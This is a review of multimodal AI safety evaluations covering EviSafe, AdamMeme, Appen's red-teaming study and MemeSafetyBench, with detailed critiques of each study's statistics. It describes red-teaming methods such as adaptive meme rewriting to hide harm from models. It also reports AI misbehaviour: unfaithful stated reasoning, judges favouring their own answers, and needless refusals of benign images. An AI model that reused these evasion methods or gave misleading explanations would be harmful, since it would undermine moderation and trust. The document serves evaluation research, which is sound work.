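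The judge's agreement with the human marks is also too low to support very strict scores. If its mistakes on the four parts of a report were independent, it would match the human marks on all four only about half the time. EviSafe's strictest score requires all four parts to be fully correct, along with the decision and the risk source. The best model reached 15%, but a different judge could change that figure a lot.

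### Does a stated reason show what caused the decision?

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show which evidence its answer rests on. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) studied cues that biased multimodal models' answers. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the subtle cues in images, even when the models specialised in reasoning. A model can also cite something that made no difference to its answer.

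Altered versions provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. If an edit changes only one thing and the decision changes reliably, then the decision depended on that thing. In EviSafe, the relevant cases are those in which an edit removes the danger:

| | Flagged the dangerous original | Then relaxed once the danger was gone | Did both | Right on both versions when the decision should not change |
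|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 74.9% | 58.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 59.1% | 93.4% | 55.2% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.1% | 93.0% | 41.0% | 81.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 37.0% | 96.4% | 35.6% | 76.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 31.5% | 96.6% | 30.4% | 77.2% |

The second column covers only the originals that the model flagged, meaning it warned or refused. A model that flagged requests at random would do both at most 25% of the time, and all 11 models beat that.

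These results are more encouraging than those from the evidence reports. Most failures came from models missing the danger in the original. When models did flag the danger, they usually stopped once it was removed, so their warnings must have depended on something the edit took out. Claude was the partial exception. It flagged many more of the originals, but it kept flagging a quarter of those after the danger was removed.

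It is less clear what the warnings depended on, because many edits replace threatening words with harmless ones, and a model that only matched keywords would also warn less after such edits. Edits that keep the alarming word but change the purpose, such as making it clear that a user is asking about a weapon in order to report it, are better at exposing keyword matching. Generated images can also contain accidental changes, which Li and Liu warn are most likely when an edit alters a whole scene.

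### Editing the evidence a model cites

EviSafe alters the evidence listed in the annotation, whereas *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) alters whatever evidence the model cites. In one example, a model identifies a racket by its strings. An image editor replaces the strings with a solid surface, but the model gives the same answer and still mentions strings. The answer doesn't always have to change. A model that identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still call it a car after the headlights disappear, as long as it stops citing the headlights.

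Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the six models, with 0.60 out of 1 on questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. A failure shows that something is wrong with an explanation, though the model may have misread the edited image. A pass is weaker evidence, and Ding and colleagues say it doesn't prove that the explanation reflects the model's internal process.

*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses edited images to test a task closer to moderation. Each pair consists of an image that breaks a written policy and a copy with the offending feature removed. Models judged one image at a time against the policy, and none exceeded 76% accuracy across 1,510 pairs. When models made a mistake on a pair, they most often called both images safe, but this doesn't show whether they overlooked the feature or saw it and misapplied the policy.

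*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) separates those two failures by adding a question about the edited detail. For example, a user asks "Can I cross now?" beside a picture of a traffic light, and the model must also say whether the light is red. Three open models wrongly approved dangerous images 78 times in total. In 61 of those cases, the model answered the question about the detail correctly. Some of these yes-or-no answers could be lucky guesses, but in 54 cases the model answered correctly for both the dangerous image and its safe twin. In most of the mistakes, therefore, the model recognized the hazard but still approved the image.

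The researchers also intervened inside the models. They copied parts of a model's internal state from the safe run into the dangerous one and measured how far the verdict moved. This showed which parts of the computation carried the verdict at each stage. In the missed cases, information about the hazard failed to pass from the image to the text that followed it. Strengthening that connection recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards, compared with at most 18 for four other methods. Such interventions give much stronger evidence about causes than a written explanation, but they require access to a model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial models. The hazards were also mostly everyday physical ones, and models might fail at a different stage when shown a hateful symbol.

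### The same evidence in a different order

A decision based on the right evidence should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Two studies from 2026 test this, though neither is mainly about harmful content.

*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested 18 models on the same material in different orders. The reordered material was answer options, passages of evidence, ranked documents, sets of images, or mixtures of text and images. The questions came from 12 datasets on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. Each model answered each question in six orders, and the study counted a "flip" if the six answers were not all the same.

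Every model changed some of its decisions after reordering. The average flip rate ranged from 24% for sets of images to 50% for mixtures of text and images. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most stable, with an average of 13.4% over the five kinds of reordering, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 19% for GPT-5.5.

This measure is strict, because a model that gave its usual answer 97% of the time, whatever the order, would still flip on about one question in six. To estimate how much flipping was random, the researchers also asked two Gemini models the same questions six times without changing the order. On questions about sets of medical images, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 3% of questions with the order fixed and 10% with it shuffled. On medical questions with passages of evidence, the rates were 11% and 20%. Order clearly matters, but about half of the flips in the second test could have happened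 without reordering.

A moderation version would have to check that the order didn't matter. Paruchuri and colleagues excluded 52 of the 70 questions in one image dataset because they referred to an image's position. Similarly, shuffling the panels of a comic strip could change its message.

### Misleading text beside an image

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) test whether a false sentence can override what an image shows. Half of their 998 cases use ordinary photographs, and half use generated images of odd scenes. Each image comes with a question and with true, false and irrelevant sentences. In one case, the image shows salt going into coffee, and the false sentence describes sugar. When asked about the sweetener, GPT-5.1 answered "sugar".

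With false text, GPT-5.1 scored only 7.9% on the odd images, even though the prompt told it to trust the image over the text. The other five models scored between 42% and 78%. GPT-5.1's score depended heavily on how the false text was written. When GPT-4o rewrote the text for 100 of the odd images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% on them.

The 7.9% overstates the effect of the false text. Many questions ask what is normal, such as "What utensil is typically used to eat soup from a bowl?" The image shows a fork, so "fork" counts as correct, but "spoon" is a good answer to the question as written. GPT-5.1 scored only 26.3% with no text and 17.8% with true text. The other five models scored higher with false text than with none, perhaps because only the prompt with text told them to prioritize the image. The study shows that misleading text can change GPT-5.1's answers, but it is weak evidence that text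 generally overrides images.

Lai and Huang improved GPT-5.1's score to 84.2% by having it describe the image before it saw the text, then compare the two in a second step. With a similar process that included the text from the start, it scored 63.7%, so hiding the text accounted for about 20 points of the gain. Hiding the text lowered Kimi-K2.5's score. A moderation system could use the two-step method to check a user's claim about a photograph. The method is less obviously suited to memes, because the caption often determines which details of the image matter, and a description written without the caption could omit those details.

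## AdamMeme: a test that adapts to each model's weaknesses

EviSafe gives every model the same altered scenarios. *AdamMeme* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead alters memes separately for each model, using that model's earlier scores to look for versions it will explain badly. Some of the team had also built GOAT-Bench, and they published AdamMeme in July 2025 to address the weaknesses of fixed test sets.

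AdamMeme makes three main criticisms of existing tests. Memes change quickly, and paying people to label new ones is slow and expensive. Test items leak into training data. A yes-or-no score shows little about whether a model can explain why a meme is harmful. AdamMeme's test therefore needs no human labels, generates some of its own items, and scores written explanations.

This only partly solves the first problem. The raw memes come from Hateful Memes, MAMI and the two Harm datasets, all published between 2020 and 2022. AdamMeme rewrites only their text, so it can test new wordings but not symbols that appeared later.

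### Sorting, scoring and rewriting

GPT-4o does all the work of the examiner, with a different prompt for each role.

AdamMeme first sorts memes into categories of harm. The list starts with race, gender, religion, nationality, disability and animals. Three copies of GPT-4o classify each meme, and a category applies if at least two choose it. A copy can also propose a new category, which joins the list if one check finds that harm in the meme and another finds that the category doesn't overlap with existing ones. "Islamophobia", for example, was rejected because the list already had religion. The two categories added were political harm and child exploitation. GPT-4o also writes a one-sentence "misbelief" for each meme, stating the false idea behind it.

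Chen and colleagues started with 5,000 memes and discarded those that GPT-4o labeled harmless. They then sampled 200 memes from each category except animals, which had only 177, for a total of 1,577. When three people sorted 200 of the memes themselves, their choices matched GPT-4o's 80.6% of the time.

In the scoring stage, the model under test explains how a meme could be harmful. Three copies of GPT-4o do the same, and a fourth picks the best of their explanations as the reference, or writes a new one if all three are inadequate. GPT-4o then compares the tested model's explanation with this reference and gives the model a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

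The rewriting stage starts with ten memes from each category and follows these steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the picture, the text, the misbelief and the model's score, along with three similar memes that the model has already explained.
2. It writes a new text for the same picture, usually by replacing explicit language with something milder or vaguer.
3. The model explains the new version, and GPT-4o scores the explanation against a new reference.
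4. If the score is lower than it was for the original, the method counts this as a weakness and rewrites the most similar unused meme next, up to a limit of ten. If the score is the same or higher, it moves on to another starting meme.

Software erases the original words from the images, and the models receive the text separately, so they don't have to read it from the images.

### Results for 11 models

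The main measure is the failure rate, the share of explanations that score below 4. In the table, the rate "after adaptation" covers the original and rewritten memes combined. The last column is an estimate of the rate on the rewritten memes alone, based on the published rates and item counts.

| Model | Average score after adaptation | Failure rate, originals | Failure rate after adaptation | Failure rate, rewritten only |
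|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.38 | 0.70% | 2.18% | about 9% |
| Step-1o-Vision | 7.44 | 2.89% | 4.97% | about 14% |
| Step-1v | 6.81 | 7.29% | 9.70% | about 21% |
| QwQ-32B | 6.14 | 15.39% | 17.53% | about 28% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 6.05 | 14.59% | 18.66% | about 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.21 | 18.41% | 20.59% | about 31% |
| Doubao-Lite | 5.57 | 23.29% | 28.02% | about 46% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 5.05 | 32.80% | 37.06% | about 54% |
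| Qwen-VL-Max | 4.92 | 35.41% | 38.63% | about 52% |
| Doubao-Pro | 4.67 | 43.34% | 47.58% | about 63% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 4.13 | 51.11% | 54.14% | about 67% |

GPT-4o had the lowest failure rate, though Step-1o-Vision had a slightly higher average score. Model size did not reliably predict performance. For example, Doubao-Pro failed far more often than its lighter version, Doubao-Lite.

The combined failure rates understate the effect of adaptation. GPT-4o's rate rose from 0.70% to 2.18%, but about five sixths of the final items were unchanged original memes. It failed on about 11 of the originals and about 30 of the roughly 318 rewritten memes. Chen and colleagues call GPT-4o the most robust model because its rate rose by the fewest percentage points, but that rate tripled, the largest relative increase of any model.

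The models' weaknesses also varied by category. Step-1v failed on 18% of the disability items after adaptation, nearly twice its overall rate, while Doubao-Lite did better on disability than on any other category. These differences are more informative than the topics of the rewritten memes, which would cluster somewhat anyway because the search moves to a similar meme each time a score falls. Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that Doubao-Lite's rewritten items about race clustered around stereotypes, anti-Black bias and dehumanisation, and interpret this as showing where the model is weak.

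### The human check

Three people scored 616 of the explanations, seven for each model in each category, following the same instructions as GPT-4o. Their average score was 6.18, almost the same as GPT-4o's 6.20. They judged 19.99% of the explanations to be failures, compared with 24.00% for GPT-4o. Agreement between the people and GPT-4o was 0.567 on scores and 0.738 on whether an explanation failed.

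The agreement score of 0.738 is hard to judge because the paper also writes it as 73.8% and gives no formula. It would be respectable as a kappa but poor as a plain percentage. Two raters who failed 24% and 20% of the explanations at random would agree about 66% of the time, so 73.8% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.24.

The four-point difference between the two failure rates is about as large as the biggest effect of adaptation, 4.73 points for Doubao-Lite. The effect could still be real, because a judge that was equally strict throughout would raise the rates both before and after adaptation. But the published check doesn't separate original memes from rewritten ones, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-4o was equally strict with both.

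The human raters also used GPT-4o's reference answers, so a reference that misinterpreted a meme could mislead them in the same way as the automatic rater. A separate check of the references was encouraging, with an average rating of 2.92 out of 3 for soundness, but the criterion was whether an answer "seems valid and logical", which a fluent misreading could also meet.

Another problem is that an explanation with a factual error can pass, because the instructions allow it a score of up to 4 and only scores below 4 count as failures. In one published example, LLaVA-v1.6-34B took a racist joke about Michelle Obama to be about a sexist rumour. GPT-4o noted the misinterpretation but still gave the explanation a 5. A correct explanation can also lose points, because the instructions reward depth, creativity and detail. The failure rate is therefore a better guide to how often a model gives very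 bad answers than to how often it misunderstands a meme.

### Does a rewritten meme keep its harmful meaning?

The rewriting prompt instructs GPT-4o to "reduce the apparent harmfulness or controversial nature" of the text while keeping the theme and "some aspects" of the misbelief. The aim is to hide the harm, but GPT-4o could easily follow these instructions and remove it instead.

The paper's main example shows how this might happen. The original meme is a crude joke about a man sexually abusing a goat, and the new text only asks whether he is treating the animal. GPT-4o recognised the harm in the original and scored 8. It described the new version as a light-hearted picture of veterinary care and scored 5. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o missed an allusion common in memes about goats. That is possible, but many people who hadn't seen the original would probably read the new version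 the way GPT-4o did. (The 5 also counts as a pass, so the paper's showcase weakness adds nothing to GPT-4o's failure rate.)

The Hateful Memes Challenge used a similar kind of edit to make its changed-text copies, but Facebook's annotators labelled those copies as harmless. Without a human label, AdamMeme can't distinguish a well-disguised harmful meme from one of these benign confounders, so a model could lose points for correctly judging a meme harmless.

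Chen and colleagues reply that people rated the rewritten texts highly for covering the original misbelief. But the average was 2.06, which is close to the middle of the scale, apparently the same three-point one used for the reference answers. Suitability for testing also averaged 2.06. And a text can cover a misbelief without endorsing it. A better check would show people the rewritten memes without the originals and ask whether they are harmful and why. The researchers could then drop any meme whose harm people did not recognise, or report disputed memes separately.

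Many of the memes are probably disputed. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made text-only tests harder by removing the items that were easy for a chosen model. When the chosen model was stronger, human annotators tended to have disagreed on more of the remaining items. This method selected existing items rather than writing new ones, but making harm less explicit seems at least as likely to produce disagreement.

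Like HarmVideoBench, AdamMeme can't measure false alarms. The question used to generate the reference answers even includes the type of harm to look for. If the models under test get the same question, as the published answers suggest, they don't have to work out the whole interpretation themselves.

### When does a lower score show a weakness?

AdamMeme treats any fall in score as a weakness, even from 8 to 7, but judge models' scores are too noisy to justify this. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), even the best judges, when rating the same response repeatedly, gave a rating other than their most common one about a quarter of the time.

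Suppose an explanation deserves a 7, and the judge gives it a 7 half the time, a 6 a quarter of the time and an 8 a quarter of the time. If the judge scores it twice, the second score will be lower than the first 31% of the time, although the explanation is the same.

Chen and colleagues reduce the randomness by setting the temperature to 0 for the scorer and the models under test, which makes a model choose its most likely output at each step. But they generate the three candidate reference answers at a temperature of 1, so a rewritten meme and its original can get references of different quality. Repeatable scores can also be wrong, and *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that forcing a judge to give the same rating every time made it agree less with people.

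But noise can't explain most of the falls in score. If the procedure ran as described, it made about 318 rewrites for GPT-4o from 80 starting memes. The search moves on from a starting meme as soon as a rewrite fails to lower the score, so at most 80 rewrites failed and at least 238, or 75%, lowered it. In the example above, noise alone would lower the score only 31% of the time.

So the rewriting usually does lower scores, but a lower score is weak evidence of a particular model's weaknesses. The same calculation gives a minimum of between 75% and 81% for each of the 11 models, so the best and worst models had almost the same share of supposed weaknesses. GPT-4o's score also stayed at 4 or above in at least 208 of the 238 cases where it fell. Rewriting may make most memes harder to explain, or it may remove some of the harm that a good explanation would have described.

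A stricter rule would help. Chen and colleagues could score the original and the rewritten version several times each and count a weakness only if the drop was larger than the usual variation between runs. They could also require the score to cross the failure threshold. They average their main results over three runs, which makes the overall rates steadier, but the search still uses single scores.

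### Comparing models that took different tests

Tailoring a harder test to each model helps developers find what to fix. It is less useful for ranking models, since one can fail more often simply because it got harder items.

Ordinary adaptive tests, such as some school and university entrance exams, solve this by choosing items whose difficulty is already known. In the simplest version of item response theory, the statistical theory behind these tests, the chance of a correct answer is

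P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model with an ability of 2 has a 50% chance of getting an item of difficulty 2 right, as does a model with an ability of 0 on an item of difficulty 0. Their raw scores would be equal, but the formula accounts for difficulty and shows that the first model is better.

To estimate how difficult items are, researchers need many models to answer the same ones. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used answers from more than 3,000 language models, which made it possible to estimate a model's ability on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 41 of its 5,600 questions. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to continuous scores, including those from judge models. Its method keeps testing pairs of models whose order is uncertain and can report a tie if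 the testing budget runs out. *AutoJudger* (Ding, Pan and colleagues) applies adaptive testing to multimodal models, also by selecting existing questions.

AdamMeme can't make this correction because it writes new items during the test, and only one model answers each of them. All the models start from the same memes, which keeps the tests similar. But after the first rewrite, the new items depend on each model's own scores, so the tests aren't equally hard.

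Adaptation changed the ranking in only one place: QwQ-32B overtook LLaVA-v1.6-34B, and the two were close both before and after. But this is weak evidence that the adapted tests are comparable, because at least about four fifths of each model's final items were original items shared by all the models. The failure rate on the original items is a safer basis for ranking models.

A fairer comparison would test every model on the rewritten items made for all the others, which is nearly 4,000 items. Chen and colleagues put the cost of testing one model on roughly 1,900 items at about $30, so this would add around $60 per model. Each model should probably skip the items made for it, because when Phang and colleagues filtered a test using a particular model, other versions of that model nearly always fell in the rankings. Some of AdamMeme's rewritten memes may likewise be hard only for the model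 they targeted, and a shared test would show which ones.

### GPT-4o as examiner and candidate

GPT-4o both ran the test and took it. The test compared its explanations with reference answers from other copies of GPT-4o, so it had an advantage even if the scoring was fair. If GPT-4o fails to identify a symbol's meaning, the reference answer will probably omit it too, and GPT-4o will lose no points. A model that did identify the meaning might even score lower for disagreeing with the reference.

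Favouritism in the scoring could add to this. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine language models judge one another's answers to 596 prompts. GPT-4o scored its own answers higher than human ratings would predict. The effect may be smaller than such studies suggest. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced a judge's own wrong answers with wrong answers from other models, and the judge often preferred those too. On average, this preference for wrong answers, whichever model wrote them, accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference in earlier experiments.

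Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some bias is unavoidable and that many newer models were trained on GPT-4o's output and tend to write like it. For these reasons, GPT-4o's first place is hard to trust. It came sixth of 15 in MemeArena, which pools references from several models. Qwen-VL-Max placed above it there but came ninth of 11 in AdamMeme. Using a different model as examiner, or human references for a few hundred memes, would show how much of GPT-4o's lead depends on being both examiner and contestant.

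Refusals left other gaps in the ranking. Claude models refused most of the questions about harmful memes, so Chen and colleagues excluded them. They also say refusals prevented a full evaluation of Gemini, though an appendix gives the cost of access as the reason. Some answers seem to be missing even for models in the table. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's failure rate on the original religion items is 12.22%, which no whole number of failures out of 200 memes would give, but 22 out of 180 would. Similar calculations suggest that this model and Qwen-VL-Max each lack scores for about 70 of the 1,577 original memes. The paper doesn't explain why, and if the missing answers were refusals, the published failure rates leave them out.

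## Human red-teaming: what provoked failures show about understanding

AdamMeme uses one model to search for another's weaknesses, whereas in human red-teaming people search for them by writing requests meant to provoke a harmful answer. Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful response. This rate measures behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about understanding.

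### One set of prompts, eight models

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) of Appen, a company that supplies training data and human ratings, tested two generations of multimodal models with the same prompts. Twenty-six experienced red-teamers wrote 726 prompts in pairs, one with an image and the other an equivalent in text alone. Of these prompts, 334 concerned illegal activity, 256 unethical behaviour and 136 disinformation. Hate was not a separate category.

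The researchers sent every prompt once to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus. In a follow-up published in February 2026, they sent the same prompts to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Each round produced 2,904 responses.

People then rated each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), with 2 meaning minor harm and 3 meaning noticeable but manageable harm. The raters didn't know which model had written a response or whether the prompt had included an image, although a response that mentioned "the picture" would have revealed that it had. Nobody rated responses to their own prompts. Seventeen people gave 47,408 ratings in the first round and 12 people gave 34,848 in the second, 82,256 in total.

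The researchers define the attack success rate as successful attacks divided by all attacks, but their published rates are shares of ratings. For example, 2,318 of GPT-5's 8,712 ratings were 2 or higher, which gives its published rate of 27%. Every rater may have found the same 27% of responses harmful, or about a quarter of the raters may have objected to each response. Raters often disagreed about GPT-5. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa but for many raters, was 0.28, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o. The 27% therefore probably includes ratings of 2 or higher for many responses that most raters considered harmless.

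Responses had about 16 ratings each in the first round and 12 in the second. This makes little difference because the number of raters doesn't directly affect a share of ratings. It would have mattered if a single harmful rating were enough to count an attack as a success. If each rater had a 5% chance of calling a harmless response mildly harmful, at least one of 12 raters would do so 46% of the time, and at least one of 16 would 56% of the time.

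The number of attempts can distort a rate in the same way. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two kinds of attack. The 89% came from choosing the most harmful-looking of 392 responses to each prompt, and the 31% from a single response. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of giving at least one in 392 attempts. Appen's rates avoid this problem because every model had one attempt at each prompt.

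### Prompts with and without images

| Attack success rate | All prompts | With an image | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11% | 5% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 19% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 61% | 63% |
| Pixtral Large | 55% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 47% | 31% |
| Qwen Omni | 34% | 35% | 33% |

These figures come from the follow-up's appendix, with one correction. The appendix lists Claude Sonnet 3.5's overall rate as 9%, but the rating counts in the same appendix work out to 11%.

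The main text gives different rates for the older models. GPT-4o's are 6.7% with images and 4.3% for text alone, which can't average to 19%. The appendix is more believable because its overall rates match both the rating counts and the rates Van Doren and Ford published in 2025.

Some conclusions in the main text are therefore wrong. Qwen VL Plus had a rate of 47% with images and 31% without, but the researchers write that text-only prompts drew more harm from every first-round model. Pixtral 12B's gap was two points and GPT-4o's was 21, but they write that Pixtral 12B had the largest gap. They also report that the GPT models' text-only rate fell by four points, which matches the drop from 30% to 26% in the appendix, but by the rates in the main text it would have risen by 22 points.

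Images had no consistent effect in the appendix's figures. GPT-4o's responses were less harmful when prompts included images, while Qwen VL Plus's were more harmful. Among the newer models, only Pixtral Large had a difference of more than two points between prompts with and without images.

Even a consistent gap would be hard to interpret as a difference in understanding. In one published pair, the user wants a singer's home address. The text version names her, and the image version shows her photograph. A model that failed to recognise her could not supply the address, so it would look safe. GPT-5's higher rate with images might mean that it had weaker safeguards than GPT-4o, or that it was better at working out what the images showed.

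In 211 of the 363 prompts with images, the image was harmless and the harm was in the text, so a model could recognise a bad request without looking at the image. Prompts whose danger depends on both the image and the text are a better test of multimodal understanding, and they seem to be harder for models. In *JOINTMMSAFE*, a benchmark of image and text combinations, models were more than 90% accurate when the image or the text contained a clear warning sign, but less accurate when the danger came only from the combination.

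### More harm or more mild complaints?

The researchers conclude that the GPT and Claude families became more vulnerable between generations, while Pixtral and Qwen improved slightly. The GPT finding depends on counting mild harm as a successful attack. The next table breaks down the ratings. When raters gave a reply a 1, they flagged it if it was a "stock refusal", a generic reply such as "I can't help with that".

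| Share of ratings | Mildly harmful | Moderately harmful or worse | Stock refusals | Harmful, leaving out stock refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 15% | 63% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 14% | 13% | 0.4% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5% | 6% | 13% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 8% | 1% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | 9% | 53% | 2% | 64% |
| Pixtral Large | 11% | 43% | 1% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 8% | 31% | 31% | 56% |
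| Qwen Omni | 7% | 27% | 40% | 56% |

If only ratings of moderate harm or worse count, the GPT rate falls from 15% to 13%. The share of ratings in the top two categories, "very" and "extremely" harmful, falls from 9% to 5%. Claude's rate still rises, but by two to three points instead of eight.

Some of the rise in mild ratings may come from a change of raters. The researchers' analysis of refusals covers 29 raters, the sum of the two groups of 17 and 12, so apparently nobody rated both generations. If the second group was slightly quicker to call a response "mildly harmful", the newer models would look worse. Qwen's share of mild ratings didn't rise, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

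The researchers tried to account for such differences with a mixed model, a statistical model that allows for some raters being stricter than others and some prompts being more provocative. For prompts with images, the estimated odds that a response would get a higher harm rating were about four times as great for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o, but for text-only prompts they were about half as great.

A mixed-effects model can't fully separate a change in the AI models from a change in the raters when no rater saw both generations. As a result, the standard errors of its estimates are about four times as large for the newer AI models as for the older ones. A table of pairwise comparisons in the appendix should test whether the differences in harm are real, but its numbers match the estimates for refusals instead.

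There is other evidence that newer models aren't always safer. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 33.7% for Google's Gemma 3, higher than Gemma 2's in every run, and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Attacks that worked on one generation drew harmful answers from another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A fixed set of prompts like Appen's, which red-teamers wrote when the older models were current, could therefore miss new weaknesses in later ones.

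### Refusals as missing evidence

A model's response can be rated "not at all harmful" for several reasons. The model may have understood the request and refused it, or refused only because of one alarming word. It may have misread the request and answered a different, harmless question. Or it may have understood everything and given a safe, useful answer. The attack success rate counts all of these as equally good.

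The Appen researchers recognise the problem and say that Claude models appeared safest because they refused so much. Their counts don't support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 3.5's share of stock refusals was 13%, far below GPT-4o's 63%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 1%. Claude may have declined in its own words, and raters might not have flagged those responses as stock refusals, but the published data can't show how often that happened.

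Van Doren and Ford recommended reporting how often a model engages with a prompt as well as how harmful its responses are when it does. Leaving out stock refusals reverses the GPT result, with 52% of GPT-4o's remaining ratings harmful, compared with 27% of GPT-5's. GPT-4o seems to have relied on refusing, and often gave a harmful answer when it didn't. This comparison is also flawed, because GPT-4o's remaining ratings cover only the prompts it didn't refuse, while GPT-5's cover nearly all the prompts.

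Refusals also depend on how the instruction frames the task. In *JOINTMMSAFE*, refusal rates for identical borderline content ranged from 10.4% to 62.4% when only the framing changed. The models' understanding of the content is unlikely to have varied that much.

A test of classification can hide the same problem. Selvanayagam and Kurti tested GPT-4o mini on hateful memes and scored all 144 refusals as "hateful" verdicts. According to their table of results, the model caught 113 of 125 hateful memes, a recall of 90%, and wrongly flagged 104 harmless ones. The model actually gave only 73 of those 217 "hateful" verdicts and refused to classify the other memes.

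The published numbers don't show how many of the refused memes were hateful, only that it was between 40 and 113. If it was 40, the model correctly identified 73 of the 85 hateful memes it answered, or 86%. If it was 113, the model answered only 12 hateful memes and missed them all. The 90% recall is therefore almost no evidence of how well the model recognises hate when it answers.

The refused images included a Pride parade and a group of Ethiopian Jews. Selvanayagam and Kurti infer that separate, context-blind filters for images and text block a post before the model can interpret it. They tested the system only from outside, so it is also possible that the model itself recognised the group in the photograph and refused unnecessarily. They also used a different instruction when they sent the images alone, and they report no repeated runs, so some refusals might have changed because of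 the instruction or random variation.

### MemeSafetyBench: real memes with harmful instructions

A benchmark can separate refusals from other harmless answers. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) presents MemeSafetyBench, which scores refusal, harm and task completion separately. It pairs real memes from public datasets with 46,599 harmful instructions and 3,831 harmless ones. GPT-4o wrote the instructions to fit each meme and a type of harm, such as fake news or scam emails.

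The researchers gave 14 open models each instruction alone, then with its meme, and then with its meme after asking the models to describe it. The table shows results for four of the models on harmful instructions.

| | Refused: instruction alone | Refused: with meme | Harmful: instruction alone | Harmful: with meme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56% | 10% | 31% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75% | 39% | 18% | 51% |
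| InternVL2.5-38B | 83% | 68% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 90% | 79% | 2% | 9% |

Adding the meme lowered refusals and raised harmful responses in all 14 models. The models refused at most 3% of the harmless instructions, so they weren't refusing everything.

Separate scores also show when a model seems safe because it is bad at completing harmful tasks. With memes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave harmful responses 70% of the time but completed only 17% of the harmful tasks. A test that counted only completed tasks as harmful would have made this small model look much safer than it was.

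Lee and colleagues suggest that the hidden meanings of memes may confuse a model's judgement, but much of the effect also appears with other images. On a subset of 514 instructions, five models refused an average of 55% with no image, between 31% and 40% with three kinds of non-meme image common in safety tests, and 26% with memes. The comparison also favours the meme explanation, because the instructions were written for the memes, while the researchers drew the other images at random from a broadly matching category. Testing the same instructions with an unrelated meme or a blank image would help show whether the meme's meaning matters.

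Asking a model to describe the meme first made it refuse more often in 12 of the 14 cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate rose from 39% to 61%. Describing the meme may have helped the model notice the harm. But it also put the harmful instruction in a later message without an image, which is closer to the text-only test that the models already handled better.

### Frontier models on ordinary and adversarial prompts

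MemeSafetyBench's main results cover only open models from around 2025. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 390 MemeSafetyBench prompts, three other sets of ordinary harmful prompts, and three sets of adversarial prompts. It counted refusals and other harmless answers as safe.

| Share of responses judged safe | MemeSafetyBench | Average, four ordinary sets | Average, three adversarial sets |
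|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7% | 92.1% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.7% | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 82.5% | 75.4% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 60.5% | 72.0% | 58.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.4% | 68.0% | 68.3% |

GPT-5.2 scored five points higher on the adversarial prompts than on the ordinary ones, and Grok scored about the same on both. Attacks presumably don't make a model safer, but the two groups contain different requests, so the difference in scores reflects both the effect of the attack and the difficulty of the requests. Sending the same requests with and without the adversarial element would separate the two effects.

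The adversarial prompts were also fixed and came from existing collections. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers because making the images takes too long and gives unstable results. So GPT-5.2's 97.2% shows good resistance to known attacks. Ma and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect similar resistance to adaptive attacks, but a red-teamer who can study the model's answers and try again poses a different challenge, as does AdamMeme's rewriting.

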